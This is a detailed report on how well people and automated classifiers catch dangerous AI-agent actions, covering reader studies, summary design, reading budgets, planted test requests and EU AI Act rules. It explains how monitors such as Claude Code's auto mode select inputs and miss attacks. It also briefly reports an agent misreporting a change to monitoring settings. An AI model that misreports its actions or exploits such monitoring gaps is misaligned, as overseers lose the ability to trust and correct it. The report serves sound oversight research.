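Several teams have measured how well people check an agent's work, from approving single commands to reviewing finished runs. People typically missed a third or more of the problems. No published experiment seems to have tested how people's approvals differ when they see summaries of different lengths for the same agent runs.

### One dangerous command per session

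In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest of these experiments. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester clicked. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured.

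Only 143 of the testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, the company's automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

The testers also added little to the automated check. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and testers refused only six of those. Having a person review everything auto mode allowed would have raised the combined catch rate by about half a percentage point.

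Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and because most of those prompts are probably safe, 3% can serve as a rough false-alarm rate. Using the costs from the storage bucket example, review with a 13.6% catch rate is worthwhile only if more than about 0.2% of requests are dangerous. At the 5% catch rate seen late in long sessions, the threshold is about 0.6%. Below these thresholds, wrongful refusals cost more than catching dangerous requests saves, even if reading takes no time. These estimates are loose because the catch rates and the rejection rate come from different people, and users sometimes reject a safe command because they have changed their minds.

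Testers had none of their own files at risk, which probably made them less careful, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because a low score for human reviewers supported its decision to make auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. It published the results in the announcement of that decision. A modest bias can't explain the gap between 14% and 89%, but the choice of dangerous commands could have affected both figures.

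Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, an AI grader found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves. If they tended to choose manual approval for risky work, manual approval would look worse than it is.

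### Too little information or too little attention

A tester could have approved the dangerous command because the prompt didn't contain enough information, or because they didn't read it carefully. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because no testers saw a more detailed prompt. A command that looks dangerous to the researchers who chose it may not look dangerous to someone who doesn't know what it would delete.

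The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that attention was part of the problem, because there is no sign that the prompts became less informative during the session. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. And even early in the session, 83% of testers approved the command. To separate the effects of inattention and missing information, researchers could randomly vary how many prompts come before the dangerous one, and show half the testers an extra sentence saying what the command would destroy.

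*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of real incidents and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, including a few of the same 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. A better summary might have prevented some of the 31 incidents, but it couldn't have helped users who had switched the prompts off.

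According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect overseer approves 99.9% of requests. Users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans, but this doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. People have more reasons to reject a plan, including taste, and a plan is easy to change before the work has begun.

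People refused a far larger share of bad actions in an experiment where bad actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people approved or refused an agent's actions as it worked. Each saw seven actions that overreached, and together they refused 60% of these. The actions, people and prompts all differed from those in Anthropic's study, so the gap between 60% and 14% has no single explanation. The prevalence effect found in radiology and visual search would produce a gap in the same direction, because these people each saw seven bad actions instead of one.

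Another group in that experiment wrote rules in advance about which actions the agent could take. When their rules led to a prompt, they refused only 33% of the overreaching actions. Their rules also determined which actions reached a prompt, so this figure doesn't show that writing rules made people less careful. Overall, the rules blocked less overreach than plain approval did. The difference in the initial randomized sample was 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 40), although only 16 people in that sample had written rules.

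Habits may also change over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks reviewers of code changes written by AI agents. Approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's changes and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of changes by Devin, another coding agent. The agents' code may have improved, but reviewers also put less effort into their comments, and the paper interprets this as better evidence of habit than of well-earned trust. This isn't conclusive, because better code might also attract fewer comments. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points, 35% had become stricter.

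### Three summaries of a web agent's work

A permission prompt shows very little of a run, whereas the standard Magentic-UI screen lists every step the agent takes, along with screenshots and short summaries. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first had twelve employees of a large technology company use this screen to run three web tasks at once.

In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three people noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the right answer. Another person noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. These results show that people can overlook a decisive fact in a detailed record, but the counts aren't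 catch rates because they reflect the agent's mistakes as well as the person's.

In a different task, an agent ordering a pizza recorded in its log that it had put three items in the cart. The user believed the entry, but the cart held only two. A more detailed summary of the log would have repeated the error.

The researchers then wrote three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design was a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could always open the full list of steps.

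| Summary design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

There is only weak evidence that the specification is the best design. Each design was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the wrong answers in the specification's set may have been easier to spot. The sample was also small. Even if all the verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the flowchart and the specification would run from 2 points in the flowchart's favor to 54 in the specification's.

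People also spent about a third longer with the specification, and they consulted the full list of steps eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation design. Some found the specification hard to follow because it wasn't written as a narrative of the run. Its advantage, if real, may have come partly from people going back to the record. If so, a summary that readers find slightly unsatisfying could be safer than one that seems complete, provided they have time to look further.

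People who accepted a wrong answer most often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart is particularly weak here because it shows that a step took place but not whether the agent did it properly. A flowchart of the storage run might show the agent listing files, checking the access log and then asking to delete the bucket. That order is sensible, but the flowchart would look the same whether the last line of the log named the other team's invoice-export service or the engineer's own storage-report script.

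In the final study, the researchers compared the standard screen with a new interface that combined the specification with links to the full list of steps. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface, but the published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. The whole gain came from two right answers that people had rejected with the standard screen. People who caught a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the standard screen, although the confidence interval for this difference includes no effect.

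Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the new interface's green ticks may partly explain why people were more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it wasn't, because a summary based on that record would show the same ticks. An approval screen with a tick beside "no other users found" could give false confidence in the same way.

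### The same facts in a different layout

Layout can affect what people find even when the information is the same. In *AgentGUI*, eight people answered questions about two agent runs, using a new viewer for one and an existing dashboard for the other. Both tools gave access to the same categories of information. With the new viewer, people answered 93% of the questions correctly and took an average of 90 seconds per question, compared with 80% and 145 seconds with the dashboard. The difference in accuracy is less certain than it looks, because one score of 50% pulled down the dashboard's average.

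The participants answered questions such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced, and the instructions told them where to find the relevant information. An overseer deciding about the storage bucket, by contrast, has to think to ask who else uses it. The experiment therefore shows how much layout can help people find information they already know to look for, which is an easier task than approving an action.

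In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a more open-ended kind of review. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs in which an agent had investigated a research question they had chosen. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items. For one run, the researchers used an ordinary chat window and file viewer. For the other, they also had a tree diagram of the agent's decisions, including the options it had postponed or ruled out. They had 20 minutes per run.

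The researchers rated their understanding of the agent's decisions much higher with the diagram than with the chat log (a median of 6.0 against 3.8). They also found the work less demanding, with a median workload of 8.8 against 12.0 on a scale from 0 to 20. The chat log contained the same rejected options, but people found them practically invisible among everything else, so Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to how easy the information was to see.

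A retention audit could miss a difference like this, because it would mark the rejected options as present in both versions. But the comparison relies on people's ratings of their own understanding, which nobody checked against the runs. In the Magentic-UI study, people felt more confident with the new interface but didn't catch more errors, so the researchers using *Atlas* may also have overestimated how much they understood.

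### Displays that add facts

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had twenty regular users of AI agents review finished office tasks, such as screening job applicants and sorting customer reviews. In some sessions, they had the original request, a checklist of the agent's progress and the finished output. In others, they could also open a graph of the run, which gave them extra information as well as a new layout. It showed how data had passed between steps and each step's inputs and outputs. They correctly judged that the task had gone wrong in 7 of 23 sessions without the graph and 15 of 23 with it.

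The size of the benefit depended on the error.

| What went wrong | Caught without the graph | Caught with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The request sent two groups of articles to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent didn't filter out reviews it had already stored | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent treated a fictional place as part of Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

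With about six people in each cell, any single row could be misleading, but the pattern makes sense. The misdirected articles and the missing sheet changed the shape of the graph. One participant noticed the missing sheet because the graph had two branches instead of three. The fictional place was a detail inside an applicant's CV, and the graph looked the same whether or not the agent had judged it correctly.

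The decisive line in the storage run's access log is much more like the fictional place. A graph would show that the agent had read the log before asking to delete the bucket, but the overseer would still have to open that step and recognize the other team's service. A graph would probably help more if the agent had never checked the log, because it would show that the step was missing.

People who looked only at the finished output noticed a problem in 1 of 10 sessions. One person saw that three CVs had gone in and three rows had come out, and assumed that the agent had done the job. People who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the request, noticed a problem in 17 of 23 sessions. Comparing sources may not explain all of the difference, since careful people are more likely both to compare and to notice errors.

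Every run in this study contained an error, so the study can't show how often people would reject correct work. The graph may have helped people recognize errors, or it may have made them more suspicious in general. Including a few correct runs would have made it possible to tell which.

### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people who could check an agent's work however they liked. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a defect that the tests didn't detect. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

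People found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They did at least one check beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of these checks could never have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

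In 35 of the 71 cases (49%), people produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in 30 of those 35 (86%) they recognized what it meant. These two rates can stand in for the two factors in the retention audit. On that reading, most of the loss occurred because the decisive evidence never appeared on the screen, which suggests that summaries could help by putting it there. But people who had thought of the right test already knew what to look for, so an overseer who sees the same fact unprompted would probably recognize its meaning less than 86% of the time.

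People's confidence ratings were almost useless as a warning of silent defects. Of the 43 they failed to resolve, 34 (79%) came with a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. After three tasks, people saw how their solutions had performed. In the next three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, but their average confidence hardly changed. The improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice.

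People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparisons within the same person, because people used the scale differently. They also spent longer on the defects they caught (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but presumably some of that time was spent repairing the code.

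Skill with the programming language seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of defects could easily have produced an overall rate well above or below 39%.

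A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The first figure comes from 12 people and the second from six, and Dissanayake and colleagues consider the comparison suggestive. If the effect is real, one correct result is enough to make people less careful, and an overseer of a mostly reliable agent will nearly always have just seen a correct result.

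### The effect of length itself

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a summary's length. The graph in the study by Wu and colleagues added facts, changed the layout and gave people more to read. The three Magentic-UI summaries differed in content, layout and the tasks they described. *AgentGUI* and *Atlas* mainly tested layout.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports the closest experiment, in which 80 volunteers each used one of four approval screens. The first screen was a conventional prompt. The second added the exact details of the proposed action, and the third also included the relevant rules and a chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth had the same facts as the third but organized them around the combined effect of the agent's steps, so comparing these two tests layout alone. The first three screens test the effect of adding facts, but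 each addition also made the screen longer.

The best-known test of shorter texts is a 1998 US government evaluation called SUMMAC. It asked people to decide whether news articles were relevant to a given topic, using either the full article or a summary produced by software. Summaries as short as 17% of the full text let people decide almost twice as fast with no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

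That result is encouraging, but it doesn't carry over directly to approvals. An article usually mentions its topic many times, so a summary can omit most of the text and still show what the article is about. The fact that decides whether to delete the bucket appears on one line of a 600-step record. The software in this part of SUMMAC was also given the topic in advance, whereas an agent's summariser has to predict which objection the overseer will care about. And a compression ratio of 6:1 would still leave 25,000 words of the storage run's record, far more than anyone would read before approving a deletion.

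Researchers could isolate the effect of length by padding a summary with true but unimportant details. In an invented example, people catch 70% of dangerous actions with a 240-word summary. Adding 960 words of routine detail lowers the rate to 62%, while adding 960 words that include more of the decisive facts raises it to 90%. The extra length therefore lowers the rate by 8 percentage points, and the extra facts raise it by 28. An ordinary comparison of short and long summaries would show only the net gain of 20 points, so an organisation would not see how much it could gain by choosing the facts better and leaving out the routine detail.

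## Setting the summary length and checking it in use

A reader study gives an organisation a catch rate, a false-alarm rate and a reading time for each summary length. To turn these into a rule, the organisation also has to consider how much harm each kind of action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

### A length for each class of action

The expected loss from approving a request unread, L, is the base rate of dangerous requests multiplied by the harm from wrongly approving one. If dangerous requests are rare and overseers read equally well for every kind of action, the best summary length depends only on L.

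In the invented reader study from earlier, suppose a wrongful refusal counts as a loss of 1 and a minute of reading as a loss of 0.02. The total loss per request is then 0.30L + 0.05 with a 240-word summary and 0.16L + 0.09 with a 600-word summary. The number in front of L is the share of dangerous actions that readers miss, and the other number covers wrongful refusals and reading time. The two totals are equal when L is 0.04/0.14, or about 0.29, and above that the longer summary is better. By the same method, approving requests unread is best when L is below 0.07. A 1,200-word summary becomes better than a 600-word one when L reaches 1, and a 2,400-word summary becomes better still at 5.5. Above about 9, refusing every request and having a person do the job is best.

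The table applies these limits to four classes of action, all with a base rate of 0.5%. The costs are invented.

| Class of action | Example | Cost of a wrongful approval | L | What the overseer reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undone in minutes | Editing a file under version control | 1 | 0.005 | Nothing |
| Recoverable with some work | Deleting a bucket that keeps old versions | 20 | 0.10 | 240 words |
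| Recoverable at high cost | Deleting files that another team could rebuild | 100 | 0.50 | 600 words |
| Permanent | Deleting the only copy of customer records | 1,000 | 5.0 | 1,200 words and the original record |

Making an action reversible can save more reading than any improvement to the summary. If the company set the bucket to keep old versions, a mistaken deletion would move from the last class to the second, and the overseer could read 240 words instead of 1,200. Reversibility also protects against a bad estimate of the base rate. If the true rate were 5% instead of 0.5%, L for a permanent deletion would be 50, and no summary in the study would be good enough.

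The lengths in the table assume the same catch rates for every class, which is unlikely. Radiologists needed separate compression limits for different parts of the body, and an organisation should test at least its most harmful classes separately.

A program should assign each request to a class based on the operation and its target. AWS warns against leaving this to a language model that is exposed to the same untrusted text as the request, because hostile text could cause it to mark the request as low-risk. The list of actions that Claude Code's auto mode blocks by default is a useful starting point. According to Anthropic's documentation, it includes mass deletion of cloud storage, production deployments, grants of access rights and commands that tear down infrastructure. The program also has to look up the target, since sending code to a private repository may be routine while sending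 it to a public one may leak it.

### When the overseer must see the original record

For some actions, no summary is enough, however long. The overseer can't read the whole trajectory, but the screen can show the few lines the decision depends on, copied word for word. For a permanent deletion, those are the log entries showing who uses the data and the storage provider's own backup settings. For a payment or a message to an outsider, they are the recipient, the amount and the full text. For a change to access rights or monitoring, the overseer should see the settings before and after, because an agent may misreport such a change, as one of OpenAI's did.

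If an action depends on someone's permission, the overseer should see that person's exact words. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that auto mode had let through and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. Permission can also lapse during a run. In the scenarios of Asif and colleagues, an action allowed earlier could become prohibited after the authorisation expired or the recipient changed. The screen should therefore show when the person gave permission and what it covered.

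### The reading budget

Suppose an overseer has 120 minutes a day for approvals and receives 60 requests. That leaves two minutes for each, enough for about 400 words at 200 words a minute. (Earlier examples used 240 words a minute, but an overseer also needs time to decide.)

If tests show that 400 words are too few, the organisation should reduce the number of requests the overseer reads before it shortens the summaries. A 1,200-word summary takes six minutes to read, so the overseer can read 20 in the same 120 minutes, and a filter would have to handle the other 40 requests. In the invented reader study, the catch rate is 0.90 at 1,200 words and would be about 0.77 at 400. With a filter, the combined catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that the filter passes to the overseer, multiplied by 0.90. Fewer requests with longer summaries are therefore safer as long as the filter wrongly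 approves less than about 14% of dangerous requests, because 0.86 × 0.90 is about 0.77.

Auto mode's full pipeline, which missed 17% of dangerous actions from real sessions, would narrowly fail this test, while its fast first stage, which missed 6.6%, would pass. Both miss rates are rough estimates, and the calculation assumes that the overseer would have caught the actions the filter missed as often as any other dangerous action.

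The overseer doesn't have to divide the time budget equally among requests. Ten requests at 1,200 words and 20 at 600 also fill 120 minutes, leaving the other 30 requests for automatic approval. Batch review, in which the overseer reviews all the changes together after the agent finishes a unit of work, also saves time. It suits unreleased code but not deletions, which would already have happened.

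Standing permissions are a riskier way to reduce the number of requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts with the name of a programming language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. AWS recommends limiting each standing permission to a specific command or resource and excluding the highest-risk actions. If requests still exceed the budget, it advises passing them to a second reviewer or blocking them when the time limit expires.

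### What the approval screen shows

The screen should begin with the action and its effects and end with the supporting evidence, so that an overseer who stops reading early still sees the decisive fact. For the storage bucket, it could look like this.

| Layer | Content | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action and what it changes | Deletes one bucket, given by its full name. Another team's service, invoice-export, wrote to it yesterday. | Program |
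| Unmet requirements | The engineer didn't name this bucket. Nobody has asked the other team. | Separate model |
| Assumptions | The agent treated any bucket without new files for 90 days as unused. | Agent, labelled as its own account |
| Reversibility | The bucket doesn't keep old versions. The program found no backup. | Program |
| Links to evidence | The engineer's request, the list of services (step 9), the access log (step 212) | Program |

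The program supplies every fact that has a definite value, and Claude Code already extracts some of these. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, it runs its own check for such work. Its classifier also blocks a forced deletion when the command gives the target only as a variable whose value is unknown. The agent can then retry with the exact path.

The program should also store the user's restrictions word for word. Auto mode rereads instructions such as "don't push" from the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that they can disappear when the agent condenses its history.

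An action should count as reversible only if someone can undo its effects outside the agent, since returning the agent to an earlier state doesn't recover a deleted bucket or recall an email. Restoring the agent's state may not fix its work either. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, it would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the failure came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

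The last layer is useful only if people open it. Suppose the screen omits invoice-export but links to the access log. If overseers open the link for one request in five, and 90% of those who do refuse the deletion, the link leads to a refusal in only 18% of cases, compared with 90% if the screen mentioned invoice-export.

People have little reason to open a link when the screen already looks complete. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and used shortcuts such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. An overseer with 60 requests a day will probably take similar shortcuts.

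The first screen should include any fact that could change the overseer's decision by itself, and the links should let the overseer check what that screen states. Optional detail works better when the overseer has a specific question, because one answer takes much less reading than answers to every possible objection. A field marked "not checked" can prompt such a question.

### What an automated check reads

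Which facts an overseer receives can matter more than how many. Auto mode's classifier, for example, receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except read-only ones such as file searches. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent's arguments can't bias the classifier toward approval, and removes the results of tool calls because a file or web page could contain hostile instructions.

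The company tried other selections. Adding the prose and the results made the classifier worse at catching dangerous actions from real sessions. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

In the storage run, this selection would leave out the decisive fact, that invoice-export uses the bucket, because the access log is the result of a tool call. The classifier would probably still block the deletion, because the default rules cover deleting stored data that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. But it would block the harmless twin for the same reason, so its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate on that pair would be zero. An organisation can fill this gap by having a program add a note to the classifier's input, such as a list of the services that have recently used the bucket.

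Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, already listed too little context about the user's environment as one reason the classifier may allow a risky action. In 2026, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including whether a repository is public and the state of its files in git, the software that tracks versions of the code. Anthropic also added rules about handling data.

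Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Anthropic had worked from, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Stating whether a repository is public takes one word, so this gain didn't require much more reading. But the new rules may account for part of the gain, and Anthropic doesn't report whether false alarms increased.

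### Automated checks and human reviewers

Running an automated check first helps because the check doesn't tire and the overseer can read fewer requests more closely. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, auto mode also blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. When the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, so a person takes over if the agent keeps attempting actions that look dangerous.

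Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its engineers write that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action. This advice is consistent with the tester study only if careful reviewers do much better than the testers did. That is plausible, particularly for reviewers who know the system and have time to read, but nobody has measured it.

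Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies should design agent products around what overseers need. They say "oversight degrades the overseer", because long hours of approving an agent's work wear down the attention and skill the job requires. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

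Some of the proposals would change how overseers approve an action. Overseers would record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what assumption the approval depends on. Other proposals concern working conditions, including enforced breaks, regular practice without AI, and a rule that nobody may give an approval they benefit from.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, so they don't oppose filtering. It is unclear how filtering affects the overseer. A larger share of the remaining requests are dangerous, and research on rare targets suggests that this would make people more willing to refuse. But the overseer also sees less of the agent's ordinary work and may become worse at recognising what is unusual. Much of the evidence for lost skill comes from other kinds of automation or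 from tasks such as essay writing, and their paper doesn't test its proposals on people who approve agents' actions.

Some of the proposals take so little time that they can be adopted without that evidence. Writing down the assumption behind an approval might take half a minute, or 0.01 in the units used here. For a permanent deletion with an L of 5, doing so is worthwhile if it raises the catch rate by just 0.2 percentage points.

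### How much review a target requires

An organisation can also start from the reliability it needs and work out how much human review that requires. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 16 agent systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent stated how confident it was in its answer. Answers above a chosen confidence threshold went through automatically, and the study counted the rest as sent to a human reviewer.

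Two of the agents were almost equally accurate alone, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its errors better. An overseer who received 60 requests a day and had 120 minutes to read would have about 5 minutes for each GPT-5.4 case reviewed and nearly 7 for each Sonnet 5 case.

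No person reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time and calculated the reliability of the whole system as

share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × 0.90.

For Sonnet 5, this is 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 0.86. Under this assumption, no agent could exceed 90% however many cases went to review. If reviewers were right only 80% of the time, Sonnet 5 would still qualify at the same confidence threshold, but GPT-5.4, which needs at least 80.5%, would narrowly fail. Since people in experiments have typically missed a third or more of agents' errors, 90% reviewer accuracy looks optimistic unless the reviewers get good summaries and enough time.

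The estimate of 0.86 is well above the 76% target because the researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases, tested it on the other half, and counted an agent as qualifying only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%. One agent, GLM-5.2, reached 76.2% with only 10.9% of its cases reviewed, but its lower bound was 72.5%, so it did not qualify. Across a range of targets, 46% of the thresholds passed when the researchers aimed exactly at the target, and 95% passed when they aimed five percentage points higher.

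The same precaution would help with summaries. An organisation could choose a length using half of its test cases, aim for a catch rate a few points above the one it needs, and confirm the choice on the other half. It should be more careful about using the agent's confidence to decide which actions a person sees. An agent's confidence in its own request gives the overseer little information, and a target of 76% would be far too low for permanent deletions.

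### Planted requests

Once the system is running, the organisation can measure the catch rate by planting dangerous requests among the real ones. The planted requests can do no harm because the software discards their commands whatever the overseer decides. Overseers should know that some requests are planted, but not which ones.

Writing the planted fact directly into the summary tests whether the overseer notices it. Putting it in the trajectory and letting the summariser work as usual also tests whether the fact reaches the summary. An organisation should run both tests, because the difference between their miss rates shows how much the summaries are losing. It should also plant some similar but harmless facts to measure false alarms.

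A perfect record on a small number of planted requests does not rule out a substantial miss rate. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent requests is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With no misses in 60 planted requests, the organisation can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate on such requests is below about 5%. At one request a day, this test takes 12 working weeks. If the 60 requests are split evenly among five overseers and each catches all 12 of theirs, the same limit applies to the group's average miss rate, but any one overseer's could still be as high as 22%.

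Most organisations will see some misses. An overseer with a catch rate of 0.90 would miss about six of 60 plants and would have a perfect record less than 0.2% of the time. Twelve or more misses would be good evidence of a decline, because the chance of that many at a catch rate of 0.90 is about 1.5%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed plants to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. That makes sense if the fact needed to catch the plant was on the screen, but otherwise the organisation should fix the summary.

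### Other signs of trouble

Overseers' behavior can give an earlier warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each request while approving just as many, disagree with the agent less often as a session goes on, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. None of these changes proves that overseers have become careless, because the agent may have improved. The measures also amount to workplace surveillance, and people may adapt to them. For example, an overseer whose manager sets a minimum reading time can leave the screen open and look at something else. It is safer to treat a change in these measures as a reason to plant more requests than as a measure of someone's performance.

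Audits against the full record can find problems that nobody thought to plant. They are a slow way to find wrongful approvals, because if 0.5% of requests are dangerous, 200 approved requests would include only about one dangerous action even if overseers had caught none. Auditors learn more by checking whether each summary was accurate and included the decisive facts, since every summary gives them some information. They should concentrate on permanent actions. They also need a copy of exactly what the overseer saw, so the system should save each summary along with the decision, the reviewer's name and the times that AWS recommends recording.

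### When to test again

Some changes require only a new calculation. For example, if the organisation decides that a wrongful approval is twice as serious as it had assumed, it can apply the new weighting to its existing test results. Chatrath and colleagues also allow recalculation for some changes in their method, but they require new runs when the agent, its tools or the kind of work changes.

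A new summariser falls between these cases. The organisation can run it on saved trajectories and repeat the retention audit without any readers. If the new summaries keep fewer decisive facts or present them differently, it should also repeat the reader study. The underlying model can change quickly. In Anthropic's engineering account, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas the current documentation gives Sonnet 5 as the default. Users can now choose the classifier's model, and an organisation should likewise fix its summariser's version if it wants its test results to stay valid.

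### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of some of these systems. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, and those built into certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and setting. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

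For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that tidies a company's cloud storage would probably fall outside both groups.

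Article 14 of the AI Act sets no summary length, reading time or minimum catch rate. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of automation bias. A company could train its overseers to be aware of the bias and still give them 60 requests a day with a summary that leaves out the access log. Their results on planted requests would show much more directly than their training whether they can oversee the system effectively.
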